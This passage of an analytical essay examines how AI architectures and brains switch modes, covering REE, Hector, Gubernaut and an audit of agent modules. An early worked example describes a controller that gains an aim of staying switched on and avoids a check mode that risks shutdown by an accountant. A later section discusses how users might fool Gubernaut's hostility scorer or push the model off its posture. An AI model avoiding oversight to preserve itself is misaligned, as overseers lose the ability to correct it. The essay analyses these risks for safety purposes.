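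Arguably, a maximising controller only computes with the system's goal. In the theory of Shenhav and colleagues, other parts of the brain estimate how good or bad each outcome is, and the controller combines the estimates. If the value of success in the first example falls from 10 to 5, low effort is worth 0.6 × 5 − 1 = 2 and high effort 0.9 × 5 − 3 = 1.5, so the controller switches to low effort. On this view, it has no attachment to high effort or to the old value of success, just as a calculator can work out a firm's profits without wanting the firm to be rich.

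The opposing argument is that the controller selects for an outcome and changes its behaviour to keep getting it. D met the same test when the bank's threat made it switch to check mode. The outcome may also differ from what the system's owner wants, because the controller subtracts the cost of effort. If the cost of high effort rises from 3 to 5, its net value falls to 4 and the controller chooses low effort, so the success rate drops from 90% to 60%. This is sensible if the owner bears the extra cost. If the cost is only a number inside the controller, the owner gets the lower success rate without saving anything.

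A controller that looks ahead may also acquire aims that its designer never gave it, such as staying switched on. Suppose the invoice program earns 1 for every hour it runs, and γ is 0.9. All the hours after the present one are then worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. If entering check mode carries a 50% chance that an accountant will switch the program off for good, the controller will count this as a loss of 4.5 and avoid check mode unless checking is worth more than that for some other reason.

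The second argument describes what the controller does more accurately. The controller selects for an outcome, regardless of who supplied the values, so it violates a strict version of the design claim. But the first argument matters for safety, because a controller that updates its choices when the owner's values change is much less dangerous than one that keeps pursuing the old values.

An engineer can test for this difference by changing the values and seeing whether the controller's choices change as the formula predicts. A controller that reads its values from a table should pass if it cannot edit the table. If training has built the values into the controller, there may be no table to change.

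## Modes without a separate chooser: the Reflective-Ethical Engine and Hector

Some designers try to avoid a homunculus by leaving out the part that chooses the mode. They expect mode changes to follow from how the system's ordinary parts interact, as a flock of birds can turn without a leader. The most detailed attempt is the Reflective Ethical Engine (REE), an AI architecture that Daniel Golden publishes on his own website, Latent Fields, along with results from small simulated worlds.

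Golden wants harm to affect an AI's behaviour because of how signals travel inside it. *the cognifold*, a post about REE on the forum LessWrong, argues that existing safety methods treat a model "as a black box and shape its surface". REE has five main parts:

- E1 makes slow, long-range predictions.
- E2 predicts what will happen next.
- The hippocampal module strings E2's predictions together into possible courses of action.
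- E3 picks a course of action and commits to it.
- The control plane tunes the other four.

The control plane adjusts precision (how much weight a prediction error gets), gain (how strongly a signal comes through), the planning horizon, the replay of stored experience, and the threshold for committing to a plan. Golden writes in the Reflective Ethical Engine's control-plane document that it does not select actions directly or compute their value, and that it "should not be understood as a discrete chooser or decision module". On this view, modes are labels for combinations of settings that tend to persist. Two of them look like this:

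| Setting | Task-engaged | Internally generative |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the senses | High | Low |
| Simulation of possible futures | Low | High |
| Replay of stored experience | Limited | High |
| Threshold for committing to a plan | Normal or low | High |
| Learning from outcomes | On | Off |

### How a mode could emerge

Golden describes modes as "stable regions" in the space of possible settings. An invented system with two settings, sensory gain and replay, each between 0 and 1, shows what this could mean. The system also has a quiet signal, which is normally 0 but is 1.2 when nothing is happening outside. At each step, the system applies the same rule. If gain is greater than replay plus the quiet signal, gain rises by 0.2 and replay falls by 0.2. Otherwise, gain falls and replay rises by the same amount.

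| Step | Quiet signal | Gain | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The quiet ends after step 3, but by then replay is ahead of gain, so the system enters a mode of pure replay and stays there. If the quiet had ended after step 2, gain would still have been ahead and the system would have returned to where it started.

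Nothing in this system stores the name of a mode or compares modes. The modes are the two combinations at which the settings stop changing. A designer wrote the rule, as Ashby did for his homeostat, but no part of the running system chooses a mode.

### A switch in REE

REE's switches work differently. Suppose that an agent has finished a job and nothing much is happening around it. Latent Fields' *Mode Manager* and the control-plane document together imply roughly this sequence:

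1. A fast classifier, which Golden calls the amygdala analogue, reads a summary of the situation that includes the agent's bodily state, any threats and its uncertainty. It gives each mode a probability.
2. A mode manager compares the current mode with the alternatives. It switches only if another mode leads by more than a margin, which covers the system's inertia and the cost of changing.
3. If the mode manager switches to the internally generative mode, the control plane turns down the senses, turns up replay and raises the threshold for commitment.
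4. The hippocampal module produces imagined futures. E3 can compare them, but the high threshold stops it from acting on any of them, and the agent does not update its beliefs to match them.
5. A sudden sign of danger can interrupt all this and force a change of mode.

Golden includes an optional mathematical sketch of the first two steps. The classifier gives each mode a score, and the standard softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials. In the simplest version, scores of 1 for task-engaged mode and 2 for internal mode become probabilities of 27% and 73%. If the required margin is 50 percentage points, the 46-point lead is too small, so the agent stays in task-engaged mode. If the score for internal mode then rises to 2.5, the probabilities become 18% and 82%, and the agent switches.

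The margin stops the agent from switching back and forth between two modes whose scores are nearly equal. It can change over time, because a stability signal increases the inertia and a stress signal reduces it.

Latent Fields' *Default Mode (Internal Generative Mode)* explains the purpose of this mode, which is to let an agent imagine what might happen, reflect on its past and make plans without committing to them. Golden considers these abilities necessary, not just a way to fill idle time.

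### Does REE contain a chooser?

Golden's documents contradict his denial if "chooser" just means a part that sets the mode. Latent Fields' *Modes of Cognition as Control-Plane Regimes* describes modes as emergent patterns of tuning, but then states that switching between external and internal modes "is not passive or emergent — it requires explicit control."

The two statements are compatible if only the modes emerge, and not the switches between them. For example, gain and replay might settle into stable combinations by themselves, but the system would then need a controller to move it from one combination to another.

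The mode manager fits this description because it chooses between separate options, holding the current mode or switching to another. Golden now treats the original mode manager as a legacy design, but he has provisionally kept this hold-or-switch rule in the current design. The control plane's list of settings also includes an "operating mode flag". If modes were only an observer's labels for combinations of settings, the system would not need to store which mode it was in.

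Latent Fields' *SD-032* describes code from April 2026 that makes the controller easier to identify. Its SalienceCoordinator reads signals such as prediction error and the difficulty of the current choice, and calculates a probability for each of four modes. Golden expects that fixing its output on one mode would end coordinated switching but leave the calculations within each mode unaffected. If he is right, the switching depends on a separate part that an engineer could remove.

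The control plane changes its settings in response to predicted harm, but Golden does not let it compute value, so another part also has to predict the harm. In Latent Fields' *Control Plane Signal Map*, he assigns the prediction of immediate harm to E2 and of more distant harm to E1. This moves the judgement to E1 and E2, so a control plane that follows its rule perfectly will still choose the wrong mode if E2 fails to recognise a danger.

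The agent also has to respond to harm in the right direction. In the control-plane document, a sudden rise in unexpected harm suppresses commitment, so the agent stops before it acts. Latent Fields' *Roadmap* describes a later addition in which accumulated threat lowers the threshold for commitment, so the agent can escape. Both are reasonable, since a robot about to step off a ledge should stop and a robot standing on a hot floor should move. But when the two signals occur together, their relative strengths determine what happens, and somebody has to set those strengths. The strength of the accumulated-threat signal is zero unless an experimenter changes it.

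Golden writes the control plane's settings as a function of five kinds of signal and the control plane's own state. The *Control Plane Signal Map* names the signals and indicates which settings they should raise or lower. REE also has a place for decisions about committing to a plan and about which part of the system gets control, but the map lists the rules for making those decisions as unfinished.

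### A better defence of REE

Golden could reply that REE has a chooser but no homunculus, because "explicit control" need not involve an agent. The mode manager subtracts one probability from another and compares the result with a margin. The SalienceCoordinator consists of "non-trainable arithmetic", so it cannot learn to prefer one mode. Neither component benefits from the result or would look for another way to reach a mode if its rule stopped producing that mode.

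He could add that REE divides its larger decisions among several parts. In Latent Fields' *E3*, he writes that "no single system 'chooses'" and compares committing to a plan with a gate that opens when no system objects strongly enough on grounds such as threat, conflict or distance from the goal.

This reply answers the charge that REE contains an inner agent, because a fixed controller without a goal of its own is consistent with the anti-homunculus principle, however many signals it reads. But REE loses most of what was distinctive about it, because its mode controller now resembles controller A with more inputs and a margin. Describing modes as regions may help someone understand the system, but REE avoids a homunculus because the controller's arithmetic is fixed.

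The reply also leaves open who makes the trade-offs. E3 scores each possible plan by a weighted sum of five terms, including how feasible the plan is and how much it resembles past actions that caused harm, and picks the plan with the lowest total. Suppose plan P has a feasibility cost of 2 and a harm cost of 1, while Q has a feasibility cost of 1 and a harm cost of 3. If both weights are 1, P's total is 3 and Q's is 4, so E3 picks P. If the weight on harm is 0.3 instead, the totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so E3 picks Q.

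In Latent Fields' *REE Architectural Invariants*, Golden insists that REE has no separate moral score or ethics module. The example shows that REE can make moral trade-offs without either, because whatever determines the weight on harm makes them.

The reply is weaker if REE learns its weights. The *Control Plane Signal Map* proposes that part of the system compare the system's settings at the time of a decision with what happened afterwards and then retune the control plane, which would give REE a partly learned controller. In REE, an agent becomes responsible for an outcome only once it has committed to an action. If the retuning reduced only the harm for which the agent was responsible, it might raise the threshold for commitment until the agent hardly ever acted.

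Golden has noticed a version of this problem. He points out that an agent could avoid all harm by doing nothing, so he requires REE to pursue goals as well as avoid harm. This would make inaction less attractive, but how much less depends on the relative strength of the two drives.

### What the REE experiments tested

Golden's project designs, runs and judges its own experiments. By early April 2026, the *Roadmap* counted about 198: 51 passes, 123 failures, 22 errors and 2 with an unknown result. The project deserves credit for publishing so many failures. The *Roadmap* attributes them to rapid testing of an unfinished system, and new versions of an experiment often follow a failure. Latent Fields' *MECH-090*, for example, instructs a working session to find out why an experiment failed, propose a fix and, if the fix is clear, write and queue a new version. A later pass in such a series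 is weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt, because the designers already know what went wrong.

The experiment labelled EXQ-024 in the control-plane document tested whether E3's precision, one of the control plane's main settings, varied with valence, meaning how good or bad things are for the agent. The project ran the test twice on the second version of REE, and both runs failed. The immediate cause was that the code fixed E3's precision at 0.5.

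Because every precision is 0.5, precision never differs from its average, and its covariance with valence is zero whatever the agent experiences. The test therefore provides no evidence about whether a changing precision would have tracked valence. Golden also says that making precision variable would not have fixed the failure by itself, because this version mixed learning signals that the design was supposed to keep apart.

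The project's records give different numbers for this experiment. Latent Fields' *V2 → V3 Transition Roadmap* lists the failed valence test as EXQ-022 and uses EXQ-024 for a test that passed, on whether the system registers that an action is complete. The valence test is recorded as a failure in both documents. In the third version of REE, another experiment on precision, EXQ-038, also failed, apparently because the precision still did not vary. An early test listed in Latent Fields' *REE V1* passed, but it checked whether REE keeps two kinds of precision separate, not whether either changes when it should.

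The experiment EXQ-223 passed on 3 April 2026. According to Latent Fields' *Documentation Refactoring Changelog*, the agent had to collect resources and avoid harm in a gradually changing 10-by-10 grid. For this test, the project reduced REE to E1, E2, the hippocampal module, a simple rule for choosing actions, and raw signals of harm and reward. The agent met all three criteria in each of three runs with different random starting points, and collected about 4.5 times as much reward as an agent that moved at random.

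The *Roadmap* announces this result as "Minimal mind confirmed". It also compares the circuit to the brain of a zebrafish larva, although Golden found the match by comparing their functions and did not base the design on the fish. Beating random movement in a small world is a modest achievement, and the experiment had only three runs. The project planned to repeat it.

Most importantly, EXQ-223 did not test how REE changes modes. The project set the commitment threshold to −1, which kept the agent permanently uncommitted, and switched off the evaluation of goals and benefits. The agent still succeeded, so this task, at least, did not require the machinery that is supposed to move the agent between exploring and committing.

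A more relevant experiment, EXQ-125, was still running on 4 April. It compared the harm that agents suffered with and without a committed mode. Latent Fields' *Phased rule_state Training Curriculum* describes the failure to get agents into this mode as a "blocker" for experiments and proposes three phases of training to overcome it. It also calls committed mode an "emergent property" of a well-trained agent under pressure, but if so, the mode emerges only after a designer has arranged the right training.

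### Hector: a handover between two chess plans

Hector is a working program that plays chess endgames, and other people can inspect how it changes mode. In *Hector*, a paper for an AAAI Spring Symposium, Paulander (2026) describes its control mechanism as being like a global workspace "without a homunculus". Global workspace theory is a theory of consciousness in which many specialised processes compete for access to a shared store of information, and whatever wins becomes available to all of them. Paulander does not claim that Hector is conscious.

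In the first endgame, Hector has a king and a pawn against a lone king. It has to get the pawn to the far side of the board, where the pawn can become a queen. It then has a king and a queen against a lone king and needs a different plan, which is to trap that king. Each plan has its own part of Hector's network, called a subgraph.

The network sends requests down and confirmations up:

1. A goal, such as promoting the pawn, sends requests to its subgoals.
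2. The subgoals send requests to nodes that either measure something on the board or make a move.
3. These nodes report whether they have succeeded, and a goal confirms its own success only when its subgoals have confirmed theirs.
4. Links between successive steps keep a later step waiting until the earlier one is finished. Other links stop the earlier step from announcing success for the whole sequence too soon.
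5. Hector takes its next move from whichever subgraph is most active.

Both subgraphs receive board information at the same time. When the pawn becomes a queen, the signal that the pawn plan is available falls from 1 to 0, and the queen plan's signal rises from 0 to 1. The queen subgraph is then the most active, so it supplies the next move. Paulander reports that 100% of handovers succeeded with a delay of one move, but does not give the number of handovers.

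Hector has no separate component that announces a new phase of the game. But a designer could get the same handover with one line of code that uses the queen plan if there is a queen and the pawn plan otherwise. In Hector, the availability signals and the rule about the most active subgraph together have the same effect as that line. Paulander also used a network that already contained both subgraphs and had trained it beforehand, so the program did not have to discover that the game has two phases.

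A harder test would be a position in which both plans are available. For example, if Hector had two pawns and promoted one, it could use the new queen to trap the king or first promote the other pawn. The most active subgraph would still win, but the rule doesn't guarantee that its plan would be the better one. Whether it was would depend on the connection strengths, which Hector adjusts as it plays.

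Paulander's other main result is a win rate of 97.0% in the pawn endgame. PPO, a standard method of reinforcement learning, reached 26.3% after about 2,900 games and 35.9% after about 11,700. Hector trained on 8,000. The difference is large, but it is not evidence that a system does better without a separate chooser:

- Hector practised on eight stages of increasing difficulty, while PPO trained only on positions from the seventh stage.
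- Hector started with a structure suited to the problem, while PPO used a small general-purpose network.
- Each figure comes from a single run, and the opponent moved at random.
- Games in this environment end when the pawn becomes a queen, so they stop just before the handover.

A fairer test of the design would compare Hector with an otherwise identical program that uses the one-line rule. If both played equally well, Hector's method would need some other advantage to justify it. One might be transparency, since Paulander can display the network's activity and identify when control passes from one plan to the other, which helps anyone trying to find out why a system changed mode. Paulander does not expect the design to be enough for complicated mid-game positions, and suggests that these may also require search.

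### Control as a pattern in the brain

A recent theory of the brain goes further and denies that control needs any controller. Daniel (2026), in *Oscillatory dynamics as the coordination layer of the organism*, starts from the rhythms that groups of cells produce. Cells communicate better at some points in a rhythm than at others, so how rhythms line up affects which cells can influence one another. Daniel calls the whole set of relationships between rhythms the coordination layer, and extends it to the rest of the body.

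On this theory, what psychologists call executive function is a pattern in the coordination layer. Like Verbruggen and colleagues, Daniel objects to dividing the executive into functions such as inhibition, because that does not explain how inhibition "knows" what to inhibit. Daniel concludes that this question "dissolves completely" if control is the pattern.

The theory also covers slower changes of mode. Acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, helps shift the hippocampus between storing new memories and retrieving old ones. Daniel writes that "There is no tuner outside the instrument," and treats such chemicals as a slower part of the same coordination.

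There is some evidence that rhythms matter for control. In one study that Daniel cites, more demanding tasks reduced the coupling between nearby frontal areas in one frequency band and increased the coupling between frontal and parietal areas further apart. In other studies he cites, researchers applied a weak alternating current to the scalp at about ten cycles per second and strengthened the connections within the default mode network, a group of regions that is especially active when people aren't concentrating on an outside task. These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be, but in them the researchers did the tuning from outside the brain.

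There is also evidence against a single switch in the brain. D'Angiulli (2026) reviews work in which the salience network's influence on other networks depends on the context. Researchers have often described this network as a hub that switches the brain between inward and outward attention. This dependence on context fits a distributed system better than a central operator, but a distributed system can still contain several controllers.

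Selection also reappears in Daniel's own account. A "top-down executive network" selects which visual contents to remember, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, uses energy to keep the system out of its default state. Daniel calls the prefrontal cortex a hub rather than a controller, but the theory still has to explain what determines which contents the network selects and when the hub starts and stops working.

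Daniel anticipates the objection that the coordination layer may be "a description mistaken for an explanation". He answers that experiments could refute the theory's claims, which are about measurable rhythms. The theory would fail, for instance, if doctors restored a patient's healthy rhythms but the matching mental abilities did not return, or if a treatment improved an ability without detectably changing the rhythms.

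These tests can show whether thinking depends on the rhythms, but not whether a controller sets them. Even if a small region of the brain chose every pattern and imposed it on the rest, restoring the patterns could restore the abilities, and improvements could come with changes in rhythm. To rule out such a region, researchers would have to look for activity that comes before a change of pattern and test whether interfering with it prevents the change.

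### Ending the regress without explaining the choice

Daniel's theory could end the regress of modes, because rhythms can influence one another until they settle into a pattern that no inner agent chose. But it doesn't explain why people are usually in a suitable mode. Choosing modes by coin toss could also end the regress, and it would leave the same fact unexplained.

A better explanation would let someone work out the next mode from the system's present state. For gain and replay, this takes a few additions. For Hector, it requires looking at the board, at least in the two endgames Paulander studied. The SalienceCoordinator should also allow it, because its arithmetic is fixed. Daniel's theory does not yet allow it for particular tasks. In a task-switching experiment, the theory predicts that coordination between brain areas will change with the task, but does not specify how a coloured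 cue produces the coordination its task needs. Calling control a pattern therefore redescribes that choice without explaining it.

Removing the chooser also does not ensure that a system can leave a mode. After step 5 in the table above, gain is 0 and replay is 1. Suppose the system normally subtracts an alarm of strength 1.5 from the replay side of the comparison. It would then compare 0 with 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and gain would start to rise. But if the alarm has to come through the senses, the system first multiplies it by the gain. Since 1.5 × 0 = 0, the alarm has no effect and the replay continues.

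Golden recognises this danger. He describes rumination as excessive replay that the control plane fails to resolve, and hypervigilance as the opposite, with the senses turned up too far and replay suppressed. REE's remedy is the emergency interrupt, which can force a change of mode even when the other settings still belong to the old one. The interrupt works only if its signal bypasses the senses that the old mode has turned down.

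## Gubernaut: a fixed controller around a language model

Gubernaut chooses its mode with a few lines of arithmetic and uses language models for nearly everything else. Sharma, who published the design in July 2026, wanted to stop chatbots from reacting badly to pressure. A language model may become hostile when a user provokes it, abandon its position when flattered, or repeat itself when stuck. Training makes these reactions less common but does not eliminate them, so Gubernaut adds a controller that runs during the conversation.

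When a user sends a message, the system works as follows:

1. A small language model scores the message for intensity and valence. Valence is negative if the tone is hostile and positive if it is friendly.
2. Ordinary code measures repetition.
3. The controller, which is also ordinary code, reads these three numbers and updates a running total called arousal.
4. The controller selects a "posture", which consists of a short instruction and a temperature (a setting for how random the model's choice of words is).
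5. The main language model reads the user's message and the instruction, then writes the reply.

A posture is a mode, because it changes how the main model replies without giving it new information. The controller never reads text. Sharma took this division between controller and model from the psychologists Nelson and Narens, who described one level of the mind as monitoring and adjusting another.

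### How arousal rises and falls

The controller first calculates how provocative a message is:

P = I × max(0, −v)

Here I is the intensity and v is the valence. The second factor is zero for any friendly message, so friendly messages never count as provocation, however intense they are. The controller then updates arousal:

new arousal = old arousal + gP − d

The constant g sets how much provocation affects arousal, and d is how much arousal fades at each step. The code clips the result to between 0 and 1.

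Sharma has not published the constants, so this example uses invented ones: g is 0.5, d is 0.1, and the controller switches to an inhibiting posture when arousal is above 0.45.

| Message | I | v | P | Arousal afterwards | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First insult | 0.8 | −0.75 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Default |
| Second insult | 0.8 | −0.75 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Default |
| Third insult | 0.8 | −0.75 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Inhibit |
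| Apology | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Inhibit |
| Friendly question | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | Default |

Each insult raises Gubernaut's arousal by 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.2, and each friendly message lowers it by 0.1. Controller A from the invoice program responds only to its current alarm, but Gubernaut's arousal carries over from one message to the next. The same insult can therefore leave the system in its default posture the first time and trigger the inhibiting posture the third time.

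The first version of the formula counted intensity but not valence, so it treated a heartfelt apology as more pressure. With the invented constants, the apology in the table would have added 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3 and raised arousal from 0.6 to 0.9. Arousal did rise after apologies in Sharma's test, so Sharma added valence and repeated the test with differently worded apologies.

Arousal now fell after an apology, but the main model's replies did not recover, because the model had no indication that the episode was over. Sharma added a recovery period in which the posture includes an instruction to engage afresh. The recovery period then began in the middle of an attack, so Sharma allowed it only when the latest message was not hostile.

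### A hostile message that sounds friendly

The controller depends on accurate scores. Suppose a user writes, "You're doing so well, considering how little you understand!" The scorer might give too much weight to the cheerful tone and return an intensity of 0.8 and a valence of +0.3. Provocation is then zero. If arousal was already zero, it stays there no matter how many messages are scored this way, and the controller does nothing.

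The controller follows its rule perfectly in this example. Sharma acknowledges the weakness, which arises because valence measures a message's tone, not the intent behind it.

A correctly scored message may also have no effect. With the invented constants, arousal rises only if P is above 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A user who sent mildly hostile messages all day, each with a P of 0.15, would never trigger the inhibiting posture.

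Sharma argues that nobody can inject instructions into the controller, because it reads no text. This is a real advantage, since typing "stay in your default posture" has no direct effect on a program that only compares numbers. But the user can still try to manipulate the scorer, whose numbers the controller uses without checking them. The main model also reads the user's messages, so the user may be able to get it to abandon its posture. Sharma has tested whether the main model follows its posture under insults and other social pressure, but not yet under messages written specifically to defeat it.

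### The evaluation

Sharma tested Gubernaut with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. Each model replied to the same messages with and without the controller. The 17 short tests, each repeated three times, included 12 provocations and 3 neutral messages. There were also five scripted ten-turn conversations, in which a user might question the model's competence or try to make it doubt what had happened.

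The same four models then judged all the replies on a scale from 1 (calm and focused on the evidence) to 5 (highly reactive). This produced 16 combinations of writer and judge. Before the test, Sharma defined success as the controller making the replies calmer in all 16.

It did so in 15, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. The exception was GPT-5.5 with Gemini as the judge, where the replies were 0.04 points more reactive with the controller, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Sharma reports that the criterion was not met. The effect varied a great deal between models:

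| Model writing the replies | Average improvement in points | Judges who found a significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.48 | 4 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.61 | 4 of 4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.47 | 4 of 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |

Sharma's explanation is that GPT-5.5 was already calm and had little room to improve. This is plausible, but GPT-5.5 was also the only model whose provider does not let users set the temperature, so the posture could influence it only through the instruction.

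The 16 results are not fully independent, because each model's replies appear in four of them. They are good evidence that different judges agree about these replies, but the replies come from only four models, and no people judged them. There is no sign that the judges favoured their own replies, since no judge's scores showed an unusually large improvement for its own replies.

It is less clear which part of Gubernaut caused the improvement. In an early practice run on other models, a bug in the test software kept the valence scores from reaching the controller, so provocation was always zero and the inhibiting posture never came on. Gubernaut still passed, which Sharma attributes to features that are always present: a calm default posture, a stable description of the model's own character and a lower temperature. Sharma fixed the bug before the main evaluation, but the same features could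 also account for some of the improvement there.

The conversations that began with flattery and ended in contempt also raise this question. Under the formula, flattery produces no provocation, so arousal cannot help during the flattery. Sharma measured how much more the models talked about themselves by the end of the conversation. With Gubernaut, the increase was smaller for three of the models but larger for Claude Opus 4.8 (1.17 points, compared with 0.75 without it).

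### Does the system recover?

Sharma considers recovery the clearest result. In two of the scripted conversations, the user attacks the model for four turns, then apologises and asks to work together. Arousal fell at each step after the apology, for example from 0.293 to 0.222 and then 0.142 with GPT-5.5. The judges still rated the replies as calm.

The fall in arousal is mainly evidence about the scorer. Once the scorer classifies an apology as friendly, P is zero and the formula lowers arousal, whichever model writes the replies. The judges' ratings are more informative in principle, but a system that never becomes visibly reactive will also look calm after an apology, and these replies had little to recover from. In the same conversations, Gemini's replies under attack averaged 1.00 with the controller, the lowest possible rating, and 3.63 to 3.75 without it.

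A permanent instruction to stay calm might therefore work just as well. Sharma has not yet made this comparison but gives it the highest priority. Sharma predicts that a model with a permanent instruction would either stop responding calmly during a long attack or stay guarded after the user apologised. To detect the second problem, the judges would need to rate how warmly the model responds to the apology as well as how calm it is.

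Sharma is the sole author and the founder of Gubernaut Research, and other researchers can check only part of the work. Sharma published all the replies and the judges' scores, so anyone can have the replies judged again. But Sharma withheld the test messages, the judges' instructions and the controller's constants, so an outsider cannot run the same test on a new model or find out whether slightly different constants would have worked better.

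### Where the judgement went

Gubernaut's controller has no goal of its own. If the main model started to ignore its instructions, the controller would keep sending the same postures for the same numbers, without trying another way to calm the replies. In the published diagram, nothing scores the finished reply and sends the result back to the controller, so it could not detect the problem directly. Unlike a trained router, it cannot learn to prefer one posture.

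The judgement is in three other places. The first is the scorer, which determines what counts as hostile. If a user writes in despair that their father has died, and the scorer gives the message an intensity of 0.8 and a valence of −0.75, the controller treats the user's grief exactly as it treats an insult.

Small disagreements between scorers can also have large effects. In the worked example, three insults triggered the inhibiting posture. A more tolerant scorer might give the same insults a valence of −0.3. Each would then add only 0.5 × 0.24 − 0.1 = 0.02 to arousal, and it would take 23 to pass 0.45. Sharma used the same scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, throughout the evaluation, and recognises that the controller may be tuned to one company's idea of hostility. A planned experiment will replace the scorer with models from other developers.

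The main model also makes judgements. When instructed to stay calm, it still has to work out what a calm reply to a particular insult would be, and whether the insult contains a fair criticism that deserves an answer. It also supplies most of the variety that Ashby's law requires, so a few postures can be enough for an endless range of messages.

Sharma also used judgement to choose the constants. With the invented constants, the most hostile message possible (I = 1 and v = −1) adds only 0.4, so one message can never trigger the inhibiting posture by itself, but it could if the threshold were 0.35. A designer has to decide whether a chatbot should overlook a single outburst, and the right answer may differ for a complaints department and a children's tutor.

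This arrangement is common in AI agents. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes systems in which a language model does the reasoning while an ordinary program around it controls things like permissions, memory and when to stop. The two communicate through a narrow channel of text or commands. This makes the system easier to monitor and restrict, but its designers have to understand which variables matter and how to pass them on. Small changes in wording or format can also substantially change the model's behaviour.

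Gubernaut's log can record every score, arousal level and posture, so an engineer can find out exactly why the posture changed. But three numbers cannot represent everything that matters in a conversation. A polite, unprovocative request for help with a fraud would leave the controller in its default posture, and any objection would have to come from the main model.

### Four modes in an Iron Age forge

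A different project gives better evidence that the judgement in such a system depends on the language model. *Deterministic Narrative Gravity* (Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado, 2026) uses a fixed controller to simulate conversations between two characters in Iron Age Iberia. Artai, a young warrior, wants to collect a sword that the blacksmith Enko has repaired, but in some versions he cannot pay for it. Language models tend to settle this kind of disagreement too quickly and agreeably, and the controller is supposed to keep each character pursuing his own interests.

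Before the conversation, a language model writes a plan for each character and chooses a number between 0 and 1 for how committed the character is to it. On each turn:

1. The model picks out what puts pressure on the character and what is new, and gives each item a score.
2. Python code averages the pressure scores and multiplies the average by 0.5 + 0.5 × commitment.
3. The code reduces the result if the character has heard new information that seems credible, or has been in the same mode for several turns.
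4. The final number sets the mode. Above 0.65 it is reinforcement, above 0.50 opposition, above 0.25 negotiation, and otherwise assimilation, in which the character goes along with the other.
5. The model turns the mode into a strategy and then into a line of dialogue. The code may also have it write some private thoughts for the character, such as a suspicion or a memory.

In one conversation, Artai owes ten coins but offers three, and claims to have saved the forge from outlaws. The model scores the pressure at 0.75, and Enko's commitment is 0.7. If that was the only pressure, step 2 gives 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.64, which would mean opposition. After the reductions in step 3, the published figure is 0.404, so the mode is negotiation. The code instructs Enko to ask for something concrete in return, and he asks Artai to help repair the roof.

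The reduction for staying in one mode shows how a fixed rule can make the character seem to change its mind. Each consecutive turn in the same mode lowers the number by 12% of its original value, down to a minimum of half. If the number would otherwise be 0.9, it falls to 0.79, 0.68 and then 0.58, and this fixed reduction moves the character from reinforcement to opposition without any inner agent deciding to switch.

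Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado ran the same code with seven versions of Google's Gemma models, and the modes came out very differently:

- With the small models, 53% to 80% of turns were in reinforcement mode.
- With two mid-sized models, 67% were in negotiation mode.
- With a large model that somebody had heavily compressed to save memory, 86.7% were in assimilation mode.

The formula and the thresholds were the same every time, so the differences must come from the language models. This is an example of relocated judgement in a working system. An engineer who read only the Python code could not predict whether Enko would usually bargain or give in.

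The comparison does not isolate the model's scoring, though. In each run, the same model also chose the characters' commitment and wrote their dialogue, so a model's run might have contained more pressure scores because its characters were ruder. A cleaner test would have all seven models score the same finished conversation with the same commitment values.

The controller and the machinery around it seem to change how the scenes end. With the three official models of at least 12 billion parameters, all nine scenes ended with the characters agreeing to do something in the future. Without the machinery, none of the 21 scenes across the seven versions ended this way. But the comparison switched off the modes, private thoughts and strategies together, so it cannot show how much the thresholds contributed. An instruction to ask for something concrete in return also makes a future agreement more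 likely. With the two small models, the machinery produced no such endings and made the dialogue less coherent.

### An audit of 25 named modules

In both of these systems, the controller's output at least reaches the language model. A designer's diagram does not guarantee this. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, examined an AI agent whose documentation lists 25 mechanisms with names from psychology and neuroscience, such as "theory of mind", "global workspace" and "thalamic filter". They asked four questions about each module:

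1. What does it calculate?
2. Is that a real algorithm, a table of rules, a simple shortcut with an impressive name, or an unfinished placeholder?
3. Does the result affect what the agent does or returns?
4. Does the module have side effects on anything else?

The third question was deliberately strict. A module failed if it only added a label to a message and the label did not change the agent's behaviour.

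| What happened to the module's result | Number of modules |
|---|---|
| It never reached the agent's output | 18 |
| It appeared only as decoration or unused data | 4 |
| The agent discarded it or pretended that an action had succeeded | 2 |
| It went unused in a pipeline that ended with a language model | 1 |

The pipeline in the last row has 15 stages. It calculates seven intermediate results and ends with a single call to a language model, but that call includes none of the seven. The language model produces the agent's answers without them, so the answers would be the same if they were removed. The homunculus has not been discharged, because the simpler parts have not taken over any of its work, though a diagram of the pipeline might give the impression that the designers had broken intelligence down as Dennett recommended.

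Several of the modules were supposed to control how the rest of the agent worked. The global workspace, for instance, was meant to let different contents compete for attention. Chen and colleagues gave it 200 different contents, and it returned a score of 0.3867 every time. Another module was meant to balance two "hemispheres", but five different control values produced the same balance.

The most relevant example is the nine-state controller, which assigns its input to a state and calculates how that state should affect later processing, then discards most of the calculation. When Chen and colleagues changed the discarded part, the output stayed bit-for-bit identical. When they connected it properly, the error on a test task fell by 52%. The task was designed to suit the module and the figure comes from a single run, so this is only evidence that the mechanism can work. But the failure was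 clearly in the connection, since the controller could do something useful once its result affected later processing.

A planning module improved even more, going from 1 of 36 tasks solved to 23 after four repairs and all 36 after a fifth. These successes suggest that the audit can identify faults precisely enough for someone to fix them.

Chen and colleagues also tested some of their conclusions by experiment. They wrote down 61 predictions in advance, covering 11 of the modules and one module from a second system. The results confirmed 53, partly supported 2 and contradicted 5, and one was worded too ambiguously to settle. Some of the failed predictions underestimated what the repairs would achieve. None of the experiments overturned a verdict from the original audit.

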